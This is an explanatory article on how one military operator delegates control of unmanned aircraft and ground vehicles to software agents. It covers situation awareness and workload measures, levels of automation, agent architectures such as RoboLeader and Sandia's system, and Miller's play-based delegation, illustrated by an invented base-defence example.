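# How one military operator delegates control of air and ground vehicles to software agents

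## The operator, the agent and the vehicles

An unmanned vehicle carries no crew, but someone on the ground usually has to fly or drive it. Since the early 2000s, armed forces have looked for ways to let one person direct several unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles at once. One way is for that person, the operator, to give orders to a software agent, a program that plans for the whole group and sends each vehicle its commands.

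Remote piloting and supervisory control are both older than delegation to an agent. In remote piloting, a person steers one vehicle over a radio link. In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automated machines and monitors them instead of steering by hand. One person can therefore look after more than one vehicle, but may still have to give each its own goals. With an agent, the operator gives an order for the whole group, such as "search that road before noon", and the agent works out which vehicle goes where. This is still supervisory control, with the agent as an added layer between the operator and the vehicles.

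Engineers often describe the control of a vehicle as three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft level or the ground vehicle on its path. The middle loop steers the vehicle from one waypoint to the next. The outermost loop covers the mission and the payload, including where to look, with which sensor and in what order. A remote pilot works in all three. One person can manage several vehicles only if automation runs the inner two. The agent also takes over part of the outermost loop, which requires most of the military judgement.

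One invented example will illustrate every step of the operator's work. A small base has one operator, one agent, four small aircraft and two ground vehicles. The operator orders a search of the road on which a supply convoy will arrive and a watch on the base perimeter. The agent proposes two aircraft and a ground vehicle for each job, the operator approves, and the vehicles set off. Later, an aircraft over the road finds a parked truck, and the agent proposes moving one of the perimeter aircraft to the road for a closer look. The operator, who has not flown any of the aircraft or chosen their routes, has to judge whether a closer look at the truck is worth leaving only one aircraft on the perimeter.

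### Why forces wanted fewer people per vehicle

The first motive for delegating control was staffing. According to *One Man, Many Robots*, a short item on Military.com in February 2003, every Predator drone in the air had a person on the ground, and unmanned aircraft could not become central to military operations while that was the case. The item describes a test in the California desert in which one pilot operated three aircraft at once, each 16 feet long and weighing 200 pounds, as they performed fairly basic manoeuvres. It gives no error rates, workload measures or comparison with three separate pilots, so it shows at most that one pilot could operate three aircraft in this way.

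*Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), the National Research Council's summary of a November 2004 workshop supported by the US Army Research Laboratory, gives a fuller list of motives. Charles Shoemaker of that laboratory named five: better survival, more vehicles per person, less radio traffic, less supervisory work and new ways of operating. He estimated that yearly spending on robotics had grown from roughly $40 million to $750 million over the previous twenty years.

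Field practice at the time was quite different. John Pye, who tested 60 portable controllers with soldiers in Afghanistan, reported that one robot took at least two infantry soldiers, one to control it and one to watch the surroundings. Scott Thayer of Carnegie Mellon University, who sent robots into abandoned mines, counted nine operators to one robot. Shoemaker's own results were better. Over 600 kilometres of runs, experimental ground vehicles covered 93 percent of the distance by themselves at one site and 96 percent at another. They ran without help about 88 percent of the time, and each human intervention lasted one to three minutes. Those figures are good for a single vehicle, but if six vehicles each needed help 12 percent of the time at unrelated moments, two or more would need the same person at once about 16 percent of the time. Separate experiments are needed to find how many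 vehicles one person can handle.

At the workshop, Christopher Miller, who designs interfaces for this kind of work, defined delegation as giving a subordinate responsibility for a task, along with some authority and resources, while the supervisor keeps overall control. In his view, delegating more reduces the supervisor's workload but leaves the supervisor less certain about how the subordinate will carry out the work.

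A NATO research group, HFM-170, studied this subject from 2008 to 2011. Draper and van Breda (2012), in the *Introduction* to its final report, list fifteen technology demonstrations in eight countries, many of them live tests with real vehicles. Sweden studied how an operator switches between ground robots, and France worked on swarms and on sharing authority. The United States showed RoboLeader, an intelligent agent that helps one person supervise several robots and so comes closest to the arrangement described here. The group had instructions to favour demonstrations over discussion of research papers, which made its work more realistic, but demonstrations are a weak test of whether one design is better than another. Draper and van Breda also recognised that once vehicles could depart from a plan by themselves, the operator would have the new task of quickly judging those decisions and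 their effect on the whole mission. This problem has become more pressing with orchestrators, which developers were testing in 2026. These agents turn spoken or written orders into tasks for a mixed fleet, usually with a language model.

### In the loop and on the loop

Military writing about such systems often describes an operator as "in the loop" or "on the loop". An operator is "in the loop" when the system cannot take an action until the operator does something, such as pressing a button to approve it. An operator is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. The National Research Council summary held that operators must stay in the control loop in military settings, because an intelligent adversary makes events hard to predict.

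The phrases fit single decisions better than whole systems. In the example, the operator might be in the loop for any move that thins out the perimeter watch and on the loop for a change of route along the road. Being on the loop helps only to the extent that the operator knows what is happening at that moment. Having ten seconds left to veto an action is little help to an operator who has not looked at that aircraft for a quarter of an hour. This is why researchers put so much effort into measuring what operators know and how busy they are.

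### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is the term for what the operator knows. Human-factors researchers commonly follow Mica Endsley in dividing it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. Suppose the third aircraft has stopped over a culvert with a quarter of its battery left. At the first level, the operator at the base sees this. At the second, the operator understands that the agent has stopped the aircraft there to examine the parked truck, and that nobody is now covering the next stretch of road. At the third, the operator foresees that the aircraft must turn back in six minutes and that the search will not finish before the convoy arrives. An operator can have the first level without the others, and a display of accurate positions does not guarantee more than the first level.

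Experimenters measure an operator's awareness by running the mission in a simulator and freezing it at a moment the operator cannot predict. They hide the displays and ask, for example, where the second ground vehicle is, why it turned and which aircraft will have to land first. They then score the answers against the true state of the simulation. The best-known version of this method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). In two studies reported in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley tested whether the interruptions change how people perform and concluded that the questioning was not intrusive.

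Having operators rate their own awareness afterwards takes less effort, but a person who missed an event does not know that they missed it. One such questionnaire, SART, which British researchers built from aircrew's accounts, scores awareness as the rated understanding of the situation minus the amount by which the demand on attention exceeds the supply. Critics object that this mixes awareness with workload. In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon and colleagues compared the freeze method with a rating scale and an interview method on a planning task. Only the freeze method's scores correlated significantly with performance, and the three sets of scores did not correlate with one another. Two experiments that report "situation awareness" may therefore have measured different things.

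More recent work mostly supports the freeze method, with reservations. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, identified 38 measuring tools, most with little evidence behind them. SAGAT had the most evidence, but there were complaints about its usability. The main drawback is that nobody can freeze a real patrol. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for a way around this by recording electrical activity in the brains of 29 participants and blood oxygen in the brains of 24. For now, the better evidence on awareness comes from simulators, where freezing the task puts nobody in danger.

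*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Some people who know what is going on still act too late or distrust what they know, so a careful experiment measures the outcome of the mission as well as the operator's awareness.

### Workload

Workload is how much of the operator's mental and physical capacity the job takes up. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and her colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. NASA calls it the gold standard for subjective workload, and many experiments on controlling several vehicles use it.

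The NASA manual sets out two steps. The operator first rates the task on six scales (mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, own performance, effort and frustration) by marking a line with twenty intervals, which gives a number from 0 to 100 for each. A high number for performance means that the operator thinks the task went badly. Six scales make fifteen possible pairs, and for every pair the operator then picks the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times the operator picks a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. With invented figures for the operator at the base, it works out like this:

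| Scale | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 970 |

The score is 970 / 15, or about 65. A plain average of the six ratings would be lower, at 47.5, because it gives physical demand, which is unimportant for somebody sitting at a screen, as much weight as mental demand. Researchers often leave out the fifteen comparisons to save time. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for keeping them because the full version yields more insight while placing a reasonable burden on participants. Readers should at least check which version an experiment used before comparing its scores with another's.

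A single score for a whole mission also hides how demand varied during it. Forty quiet minutes and two desperate ones can produce a middling score, and this pattern is likely when an agent handles the routine work. The manual allows ratings after each segment of a task, which helps show the variation.

### What automation leaves to the operator

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the central difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), before any of these systems existed. She wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever tasks the designer could not think how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operator must also watch the automation and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that people are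 badly placed to do either.

On watching, she cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer has the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, using the human judgement that the designers had already found inadequate.

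Taking over is harder still. A person who controls a process by hand keeps a mental picture of its state, made up of predictions and decisions already taken, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get the feel of the plant. An operator who must step in at once has no such picture and acts on minimal information. Skills also fade without use, and a takeover usually comes when something is wrong and more skill than average is needed. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

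At the base, the operator therefore no longer makes the small routine decisions, such as which aircraft goes first or which one is short of battery, that would have kept them informed. If an aircraft goes down by the road after weeks of smooth running, while another is swapping places with it, the operator must work out what the agent was doing before deciding how to respond.

Bainbridge's argument is about industrial plants, and she based it on earlier studies and industrial experience rather than an experiment of her own. The half-hour limit applies to displays where almost nothing happens, and six vehicles on two jobs will seldom be that quiet. Losing the running picture seems the more serious problem here, because each time the agent changes the plan, the operator's picture becomes more outdated. Bainbridge also distinguished processes that can simply be shut down from those that someone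 must stabilise first. Her example of the second kind was an aircraft in flight, whereas a ground vehicle can usually stop where it is.

Her remedies have drawbacks. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical, but an operator who flies one aircraft by hand is neglecting five other vehicles. If operators must check the computer's decisions in detail, she wanted it to decide by methods and at a speed that they could follow, even where another method would be more efficient. Keeping the operator busy with checking is not enough either. She cited a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer aid than without it, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

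## Deciding how much authority the agent gets

Before giving a first order, the operator at the base needs to know which software will receive it and what that software may do without asking. The first depends on the choice of structure: one agent over all six vehicles, several agents with different jobs, or software on each vehicle that helps divide the work. The second depends on the level of authority chosen for the agent. Structure and authority together largely determine how much the operator has to check and how much the operator will know when something goes wrong.

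### How to arrange the agents

RoboLeader, the US Army agent that took part in the NATO demonstrations, has the simplest structure. The robots avoid collisions and find their own way to a given point. RoboLeader collects information from them, plans for the group and sends out commands and waypoints. *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and Qu, 2011) describes how the agent plans when four ground robots chase a truck through city streets. The agent first identifies the intersections around the truck, including those it could escape through. It then works out a path from every robot to every intersection, so four robots and four intersections give 16 paths. The agent assigns the robot with the shortest path to its intersection first, then the next closest, until every robot has a place. Robots block the escape routes before any of them moves in behind the truck. As the truck moves, the agent repeats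 the calculation.

Assigning the closest vehicle first is quick, but it can give a poor result for the group. Suppose one aircraft can reach the north end of the road in 1 minute and the south end in 2, while another needs 2 minutes to reach the north end and 9 to reach the south. The rule sends the first aircraft north and the second south, so the road is not fully covered for 9 minutes. Swapping them would put both in place in 2 minutes.

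The operator deals with RoboLeader instead of with each robot, and can accept, change or reject its plan. The screen shows a map, the recommended routes and live video from each robot, but not the paths that the agent compared and discarded. If the agent fails, the operator has to take over all the planning for the group at once.

*An Intelligent Interface-Agent Framework for Supervisory Command and Control* (Wood, Zaientz and colleagues, 2004) splits the work among agents modelled on a military staff. The user is an Army company commander with both soldiers and robots. The commander gives orders to a tasking agent, for example by selecting a unit on the map with a light pen and dragging it to a target. The agent prompts for the type of mission and proposes a plan, which the commander corrects and confirms. A coordinating agent gives the vehicles detailed instructions and handles communication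 between units. A monitoring agent gathers and combines their reports and selects what the commander should see.

In the demonstration, a simulated assault on a walled compound, the plan called for a specific type of sensor at a certain point. The tasking agent found a free aircraft with that sensor, and the coordinating agent sent it there. When an aircraft could not finish its task, the coordinating agent notified the tasking agent, which assigned another aircraft or told the commander that the plan had a problem. Wood and colleagues call this a modest demonstration of a narrow set of functions.

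This structure filters out the most information before it reaches the operator. If the commander is dealing with an ambush, the monitoring agent files a report that another unit is still "Okay" without showing it. That saves attention but makes silence hard to interpret. An operator who has heard nothing from the perimeter for ten minutes cannot tell whether all is well, the monitoring agent judged a report unimportant, or the agent has stopped working. If that agent failed, orders would still go out as usual while the operator's information became increasingly outdated, which could be harder to notice than a complete stop. Showing the time of each vehicle's last report would help. The demonstration covered losing a vehicle, which is a different problem from losing a staff agent.

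Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories gave the vehicles a larger part in the planning. According to Sandia's *One-Control Many*, one operator directs three to six ground and air vehicles by stating outcomes, such as getting a camera on a target, instead of movements. Buerger, Love and colleagues (2019), in *System and method for operator control of heterogeneous unmanned system teams*, a patent, set out the method. The operator enters a list of objectives. The software on each vehicle estimates what every objective would cost that vehicle:

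C(i, j) = β₁M₁(i, j) + β₂M₂(i, j) + … + βₙMₙ(i, j)

Here i is the vehicle and j the objective. Each M is a measure such as time to arrive, energy used or chance of failure, and each β is a weight that the operator can change during the mission. A vehicle that lacks the necessary sensor gets an extremely high cost. An optimiser then looks for the set of assignments with the lowest total:

J = Σᵢ Σⱼ C(i, j) z(i, j)

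In the version that Buerger and colleagues built, z is 1 if vehicle i gets objective j and 0 if it does not. Each vehicle has at most one objective, and each objective has at most one vehicle. A small penalty for switching keeps vehicles from repeatedly changing tasks.

The parked truck shows how the weights affect which aircraft goes. Suppose that a perimeter aircraft could reach it in 2 minutes but, flying into the wind, would use 12 percent of its battery, while an aircraft further along the road would need 5 minutes and 4 percent. With a weight of 1 for each minute and 0.25 for each percentage point of battery, the totals are 5 and 6, so the perimeter aircraft goes because its total is lower. If the operator raises the battery weight to 0.5, the totals become 8 and 7, and the road aircraft goes instead, without the operator having named either one. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator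 Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, support letting operators adjust the weights because such formulas normally contain only the variables that the designers identified at the start, with fixed weights.

Adjusting the weights affects only the factors already in the formula, and neither sum includes the danger of leaving the perimeter thinly guarded. The operator would have to enter the perimeter watch as an objective. Each objective gets only one vehicle, so keeping two aircraft there takes two objectives.

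Sandia's operator can control vehicles more directly than users of the other two systems. Besides setting objectives, the operator can assign a particular vehicle to one, give it waypoints or drive it by remote control. The operator also receives sensor feeds directly. However, the system combines its estimates of time, energy and risk into one number for each pairing of vehicle and objective, so an operator who sees only the final assignment cannot tell a clear choice from a near tie. The optimiser can run across the vehicles, but Buerger and colleagues ran it at one station. If that station fails, the vehicles get no new assignments, though those with enough onboard software could continue their last task. Running the optimiser across the vehicles removes this single point of failure but makes it depend on the radio links between them.

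None of these designers compared the three structures using the same operators and mission. For six vehicles, the most sensible starting point seems to be one agent, with the operator keeping direct access to each vehicle as in Sandia's design. The operator then has one plan to follow and can bypass the agent if it fails. A staff of agents makes more sense for a commander whose forces produce more reports than one person can read.

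### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale of authority comes from work on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control such machines with different degrees of automation. Their original table took up three pages, and later writers usually shorten it to ten lines:

| Level | What the computer does | Authority |
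|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | None |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Advise |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advise |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Advise |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Act after approval |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Act unless vetoed |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Act and report |
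| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Beyond act and report |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it selects the event for reporting | Beyond act and report |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Full autonomy |

An operator is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. At level 7, the operator learns of an action only after it has begun and can reverse it only if there is still time. At level 8 and above, the operator might never learn of it.

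A single number is too crude to describe a whole system. The monitoring agent in the virtual staff decides which reports to pass on, which resembles level 9, even though the commander approves every plan. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions that can each have their own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. They also warned that automation changes a person's work rather than just removing part of it, and can create new work in coordinating with the machine.

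For the base, a reasonable set of levels might look like this:

| Function | Task at the base | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Pointing the cameras along the road | 7 | A wrong view costs little and is easy to correct |
| Analysing information | Ranking the vehicles and people seen on video | 4 | The operator may recognise something that the agent ranked low |
| Deciding, routine | Replacing an aircraft that is low on battery | 6 | Delay could lose the aircraft, and the task stays the same |
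| Deciding, between tasks | Moving a perimeter aircraft to the road | 5 | The operator must weigh one danger against another |
| Acting | Flying an approved route and avoiding obstacles | 7 | The vehicle reacts faster than the operator could |

These levels are a judgement, and another commander might set them differently. Deciding has two rows because the same agent's decisions can have very different consequences. The table leaves out the use of force, which needs its own rules.

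The functions also depend on one another. If the agent's analysis never marks the parked truck, the agent will never propose a closer look, and the operator will have no move to approve. Requiring approval for decisions therefore gives the operator less control than it seems to if the agent alone decides what the operator sees. This is why the agent at the base should rank what it finds without hiding the rest.

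### What the RoboLeader experiments found

Two US Army experiments varied how much the same agent did and measured the effects. In the pursuit study by Chen and colleagues, 28 people with an average age of 21 used four ground robots to trap a truck moving at about 3 miles an hour. An unmanned aircraft, which the participants did not direct, supplied the truck's position on the map. Participants also had to spot armed insurgents in the robots' video. Each person worked under four conditions. In the manual condition, they set every waypoint. In two semi-automatic conditions, they picked an end point for each robot and the agent, RoboLeader, worked out the route. One of these conditions added bar graphs showing how well the robots were closing in. In the fully automatic condition, RoboLeader also proposed the end points.

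Participants trapped the truck more often with the agent than under manual control, and the difference was statistically significant. The success rate was 63 percent in the manual condition, 96 percent in the semi-automatic condition without graphs, and 86 percent in both the semi-automatic condition with graphs and the fully automatic condition. With 28 participants, the gap between 96 and 86 percent is about three people, so it is no reason to prefer one form of help over another.

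The fully automatic condition did best on a finer score of how well the robots surrounded the truck. But RoboLeader's own planning method produced that score, which gave the agent an advantage. The share of participants who trapped the truck is the fairer measure.

The agent's help with the chase did not improve participants' search for insurgents. They found between 61 and 64 percent of the insurgents in every condition, and their situation awareness did not differ between conditions. Workload averaged 63.9 in the manual condition and 58.4 in the other three together. That difference was significant, but a comparison of all four conditions found no significant difference. Chen and colleagues noted that the truck's low speed made the chase fairly easy, and they expected the agent to be more useful with a faster truck.

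The 63 percent also gives a rough idea of how well operators would manage if the agent failed. It is probably optimistic, because those participants had planned by hand from the start and did not have to take over in the middle of a chase.

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, tested how people control a mixed group of air and ground vehicles. Thirty people, with an average age of 24.7, each played a commander in a manned vehicle travelling through a simulated city with one unmanned aircraft and one ground robot. They had to keep the three vehicles set distances apart and change the route when a report or a roadblock required it, while watching camera feeds from all sides of their own vehicle and clicking on armed people and vehicles. They trained for about an hour and then completed three missions, each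 designed to take 25 to 40 minutes.

In the manual condition, participants did everything themselves. In the semi-automatic condition, the system kept the vehicles at the right distances. In the fully automatic condition, it also proposed new routes, which participants could accept, reject or change.

| Measure | Manual | Semi-automatic | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
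| False alarms per mission | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |
| Share of mission spent looking at the map | 37.4% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Share spent looking at the front centre camera | 26.3% | 36.0% | 35.8% |

Almost all the benefit for finding targets came from the first step. The agent never looked for targets, so it could help only by freeing the participants' attention. Eye tracking showed that when participants no longer had to stop and start vehicles to keep their distances, they spent about half as much time on the map, and much of the freed time went to the front camera. Handing over route planning as well freed less than another 1% of mission time. Participants felt less busy, but they didn't look at the cameras more or find more targets.

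This result suggests that the base may gain more from delegating the routine work that constantly draws the operator's eyes to the map than from delegating larger decisions that come up a few times in a mission. Keeping those decisions with the operator adds some workload, but in this experiment it did not lead to more missed targets.

Wright and colleagues conclude that RoboLeader improved awareness, but the differences in awareness scores between the three conditions were not statistically significant. Researchers have long recommended middle levels of automation because operators who stay involved know more about what is happening. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes these levels as a way to improve awareness and reduce the trouble people have after dropping out of the loop. Neither RoboLeader experiment found better awareness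 at the middle level than at the top one, but both were unlikely to, because even the condition they called fully automatic gave the agent limited authority. The operator could reject every route, which is level 5 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, and only the spacing of the convoy reached level 7. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about an agent that chooses routes by itself.

Other RoboLeader experiments varied the number of robots and the reliability of the agent's advice. Adding robots gives the operator more to keep track of, while less reliable advice needs more checking.

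### Why better navigators did worse at the highest level

The convoy averages combine participants who responded differently to automation. Before the missions, participants took a spatial orientation test, in which they imagined facing another way and worked out directions from there. Wright and colleagues split them at the middle score into two groups of 15. The low scorers found more targets with each increase in automation. The high scorers found the most targets in the semi-automatic condition, and in the fully automatic one they found about as many as the low scorers.

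Wright and colleagues suggest that skilled participants disengaged once the agent planned the routes, or became complacent and trusted the system too much. This is plausible because planning a route makes a person relate the map to the streets shown on camera, which good navigators do well. Someone who only approves routes has less reason to keep doing this and may be slower to see where the next threat could appear.

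The experiment did not confirm that explanation. Awareness does not account for the drop, because the high scorers kept better awareness than the low scorers in all three conditions. The eye-tracking data did not show that automation's effect on how often people fixed their gaze depended on spatial ability. Pupils were smallest in the fully automatic condition, which can mean less effort or less interest, but this was an average across all participants. A second spatial test, in which people compared drawings of cubes, showed no such pattern. With 15 people in each group and several traits tested, there is a serious possibility that the drop was due to chance.

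Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that a level that suits the average operator also suits the best ones. In the manual condition, low scorers answered only 57.4 percent of the awareness questions correctly, against 84.0 percent for high scorers. The agent brought the low scorers close to the high scorers, who had less to gain from it. An armed force that selects operators for spatial ability might therefore benefit less from the highest level than these averages suggest.

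### Who changes the level during a mission

The best level of authority may also change within one mission. When the road is quiet, the operator has time to approve each replacement of an aircraft, but when the convoy is under fire, requests for approval distract the operator. In adaptable automation, the operator changes the agent's level of authority, while in adaptive automation the system changes it in response to an event, a drop in performance or signs that the operator is overloaded.

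*Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations*, a Mobility Engineering brief on work for the Air Force Research Laboratory, supports changing the division of work as workload or fatigue changes. It argues that this brings more benefit than simply replacing people with machines. This is an argument against giving the agent a fixed level of authority, but it leaves open who should adjust that level.

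With adaptable automation, the operator always knows the current level because they set it. Sandia's layers work this way, since the operator can take over an assignment, a route or the steering and later hand it back. The patent shows how to build such controls, but not whether operators use them at the right moment. Changing the level takes attention, and operators most need to hand over work when they have no attention to spare. They may also not notice that they are overloaded.

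Adaptive automation removes that burden but needs a reliable trigger. Eye movements are one candidate, and in the convoy experiment Wright and colleagues compared them with the workload that participants reported. In the manual condition, people who fixed their gaze on more points tended to report higher workload, with a correlation of 0.47 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). With the agent's help, the correlation fell to 0.07 in the semi-automatic condition and 0.27 in the fully automatic one, and neither was statistically significant. The correlation between reported workload and the length of eye jumps declined similarly. Pupil size was unrelated to reported workload in every condition.

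A trigger tuned on manual control might therefore stop working once the agent took over part of the job. The data do not rule out eye tracking altogether, because they compare different people over whole missions. An adaptive system would follow changes in one person from minute to minute, which could work better.

A wrong trigger can do harm by raising or lowering the agent's authority. If the system raises it without the operator noticing, the operator may wait for an approval request that never comes while an aircraft leaves the perimeter. If the system lowers it because the operator seems idle, several decisions may arrive just as the operator has begun to study the truck. If the level keeps changing, the operator would also have to remember which one applies.

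Wright and colleagues argue that adaptation should also account for the operator's skill. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because the experimenters fixed the level for each mission and no person or system could change it. A simpler use of the finding would be to choose a starting level for each operator in training.

On present evidence, adaptable automation is the safer starting point, with some help from the agent. When several requests are waiting, the agent could suggest a change to its authority, such as replacing aircraft without approval for the next ten minutes, and the operator could accept with one press. The operator would still need to notice the suggestion, but would not have to think of the change or search for the control.

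### Dividing the work by role

Fixed roles are another way to avoid repeated changes of level. A US Air Force study compared two ways for an operator and a teammate to share a simulated base-defence mission. In one, the operator directed the work, as in supervisory control. In the other, the partners divided the work by role. Some participants had a human teammate and others an autonomous one, and all tried both arrangements in simpler and more complex missions. This design can separate the effect of how the work is divided from the effect of having software as a partner.

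If authority at the example base were divided by role, the agent might look after the perimeter and the operator the road, and neither would have to ask the other about ordinary matters. The parked truck would involve both roles, because a closer look at it would serve the operator's role but require an aircraft assigned to the agent's. Somebody has to have authority over both roles, and in a military unit that will be the operator.

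Strenzke (2019), in *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution*, a German dissertation on helicopters that work with unmanned aircraft, doubts that anyone can find a good division of work between people and planning software in advance, because their strengths differ and it is hard to predict which of them a given problem will suit. He therefore built a mixed-initiative planner, in which either side could propose changes to the plan and start carrying them out. Eight German Army aviators flew full simulated missions with and without the planner and found its advice more useful than hindering. Eight people are too few for firm statistics, and Strenzke relied mainly on their opinions. Letting either side start changes also means that the two can start conflicting ones. The operator's order must then prevail if the arrangement is to remain delegation in Miller's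 sense, with the supervisor in overall control.

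## Giving orders as plays, goals and constraints

Once the agent's authority is settled, the operator at the base can give a first order. It could set every turn of every vehicle, which would leave the agent nothing to plan, or be as broad as "keep the convoy safe", which would leave almost everything open. Miller and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman argued that an operator should be able to choose how much to spell out, as a supervisor does with trained subordinates. An officer can tell an experienced patrol just to check a road, or can also name the route, the formation and the places to stop.

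Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, says that delegation requires a supervisor who knows what the subordinate can and cannot do, a subordinate who knows the work well, and a common language for tasks, goals and limits. Where there is doubt about the subordinate's abilities, the supervisor has to give closer instructions. Soldiers learn in training what "check the road" includes, but a designer has to write it down beforehand for an agent.

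### Five ways of giving an order

Miller lists five ways of delegating, which an operator can combine. The orders below are invented for the base:

| Way of delegating | Order at the base | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Find out before noon whether the road is clear" | Achieve this by any available means |
| Full or partial plan | "Send two aircraft up the road, then a ground vehicle" | Follow the steps, whatever the outcome |
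| Negative constraint | "Do not fly over the village" | Avoid it |
| Positive constraint, or stipulation | "Film the culvert on the way" | Include it |
| Policy | "Guarding the perimeter matters more than finishing the road early" | Choose between courses of action by this standard |

For the first four, the agent must also report if it cannot comply. A policy only ranks outcomes, so the agent aims for the highest-ranked outcome it can achieve.

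A plan requires the agent to carry out particular steps, while a goal requires it to achieve a result. If fog covers the road, the vehicles can follow the plan in the table, travel the whole road, see nothing and come home, and the agent has still carried out the order. If the operator had ordered the goal instead, the agent would have to try something else or report that it cannot get the information in time. A goal suits an operator who cares only about the result. A plan is better when the operator knows something that isn't in the agent's data, such as which end of the road attackers used last time.

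Under Miller's rule for negative constraints, the agent avoids the forbidden action if possible and reports if it cannot. Miller does not say when the agent should report. If people in the village have been shooting at aircraft, a report after the flight is useless. The agent at the base should therefore treat such a constraint as binding until the operator lifts it.

### What a play contains

A play is a named group task. The idea comes from team sports, where a coach calls a move by name and the players work out the details. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) describes a play as a goal and a limited range of methods for reaching it. A method outside that range does not count as the play, even if it would achieve the goal. For example, sending the convoy's first truck ahead would show whether the road is clear, but it would not count as an air search.

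Miller and Honeywell Laboratories built a prototype for planning the missions of unmanned combat aircraft, with three plays: interdiction, airfield denial and suppression of enemy air defences. The operator's screen and the planning software both use the same hierarchical task model, which breaks each mission into parts, and those parts into simple actions that the aircraft's control software can perform. Airfield denial always includes a flight in, an attack and a flight out. It may also include an attack on air defences before or during the main attack. The flight in consists of a take-off and one or more legs, with the aircraft either in formation or dispersed.

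An operator who picks airfield denial must supply four details: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator can then choose the aircraft, the formation or an altitude limit, or press "Finish Plan" and let the planner decide the rest. At each step, the menu offers only options that are still feasible. As few as five selections were enough for a workable plan for several aircraft. The prototype did not accept goals or negative constraints, and operators could not define new plays, though Miller thought the design allowed for all three.

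A similar play for searching the road might look like this:

| Part of the play | The operator must give | The operator may fix or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to the road | Nothing | Which aircraft, altitude |
| Search it | Both ends of the road, deadline | Who takes which stretch, direction, camera |
| Examine anything suspicious | Nothing | How long to circle |
| Return | Nothing | Landing place, battery reserve |

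The planner works down this hierarchy, turning each part into smaller actions, and each choice narrows the ones that remain. Suppose the road runs 18 kilometres from the base gate, and the operator asks for a search by two aircraft within 25 minutes. Each covers 1.2 kilometres a minute in ordinary flight and 0.6 while searching. The battery lasts 40 minutes, of which 5 are a reserve, so no flight may take longer than 35 minutes. The planner could start with an equal split and then move the boundary between the two stretches:

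| Near and far stretch | Search complete after | Flight of near aircraft | Flight of far aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 km and 9 km | 22.5 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 37.5 minutes |
| 12 km and 6 km | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 minutes |

The equal split meets the deadline but keeps the far aircraft in the air too long. The uneven split meets both the deadline and the limit on flight time. The operator did not choose the 12-kilometre boundary and may not notice it.

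Suppose the operator raises the reserve to 10 minutes. No flight may then exceed 30 minutes, and flying to the far end and back takes all of that, so no division of the road will work, even with more aircraft. The planner has to report that it cannot satisfy the order, as Miller's prototype did when, for instance, the targets were too far away for the aircraft's fuel. If the agent also reports that the far end is out of range with this reserve, the operator can send a ground vehicle there or accept a smaller reserve, instead of guessing which instruction to relax.

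A feasible plan can also become infeasible when conditions change. The 35-minute flight has no slack, so a headwind would make the plan fail. Miller wanted planners used during a mission to keep checking for such changes and report when a plan was no longer likely to succeed. He also noted that a play written for planning on the ground needs adjusting for vehicles already at work, because an aircraft circling over the road does not need to take off again.

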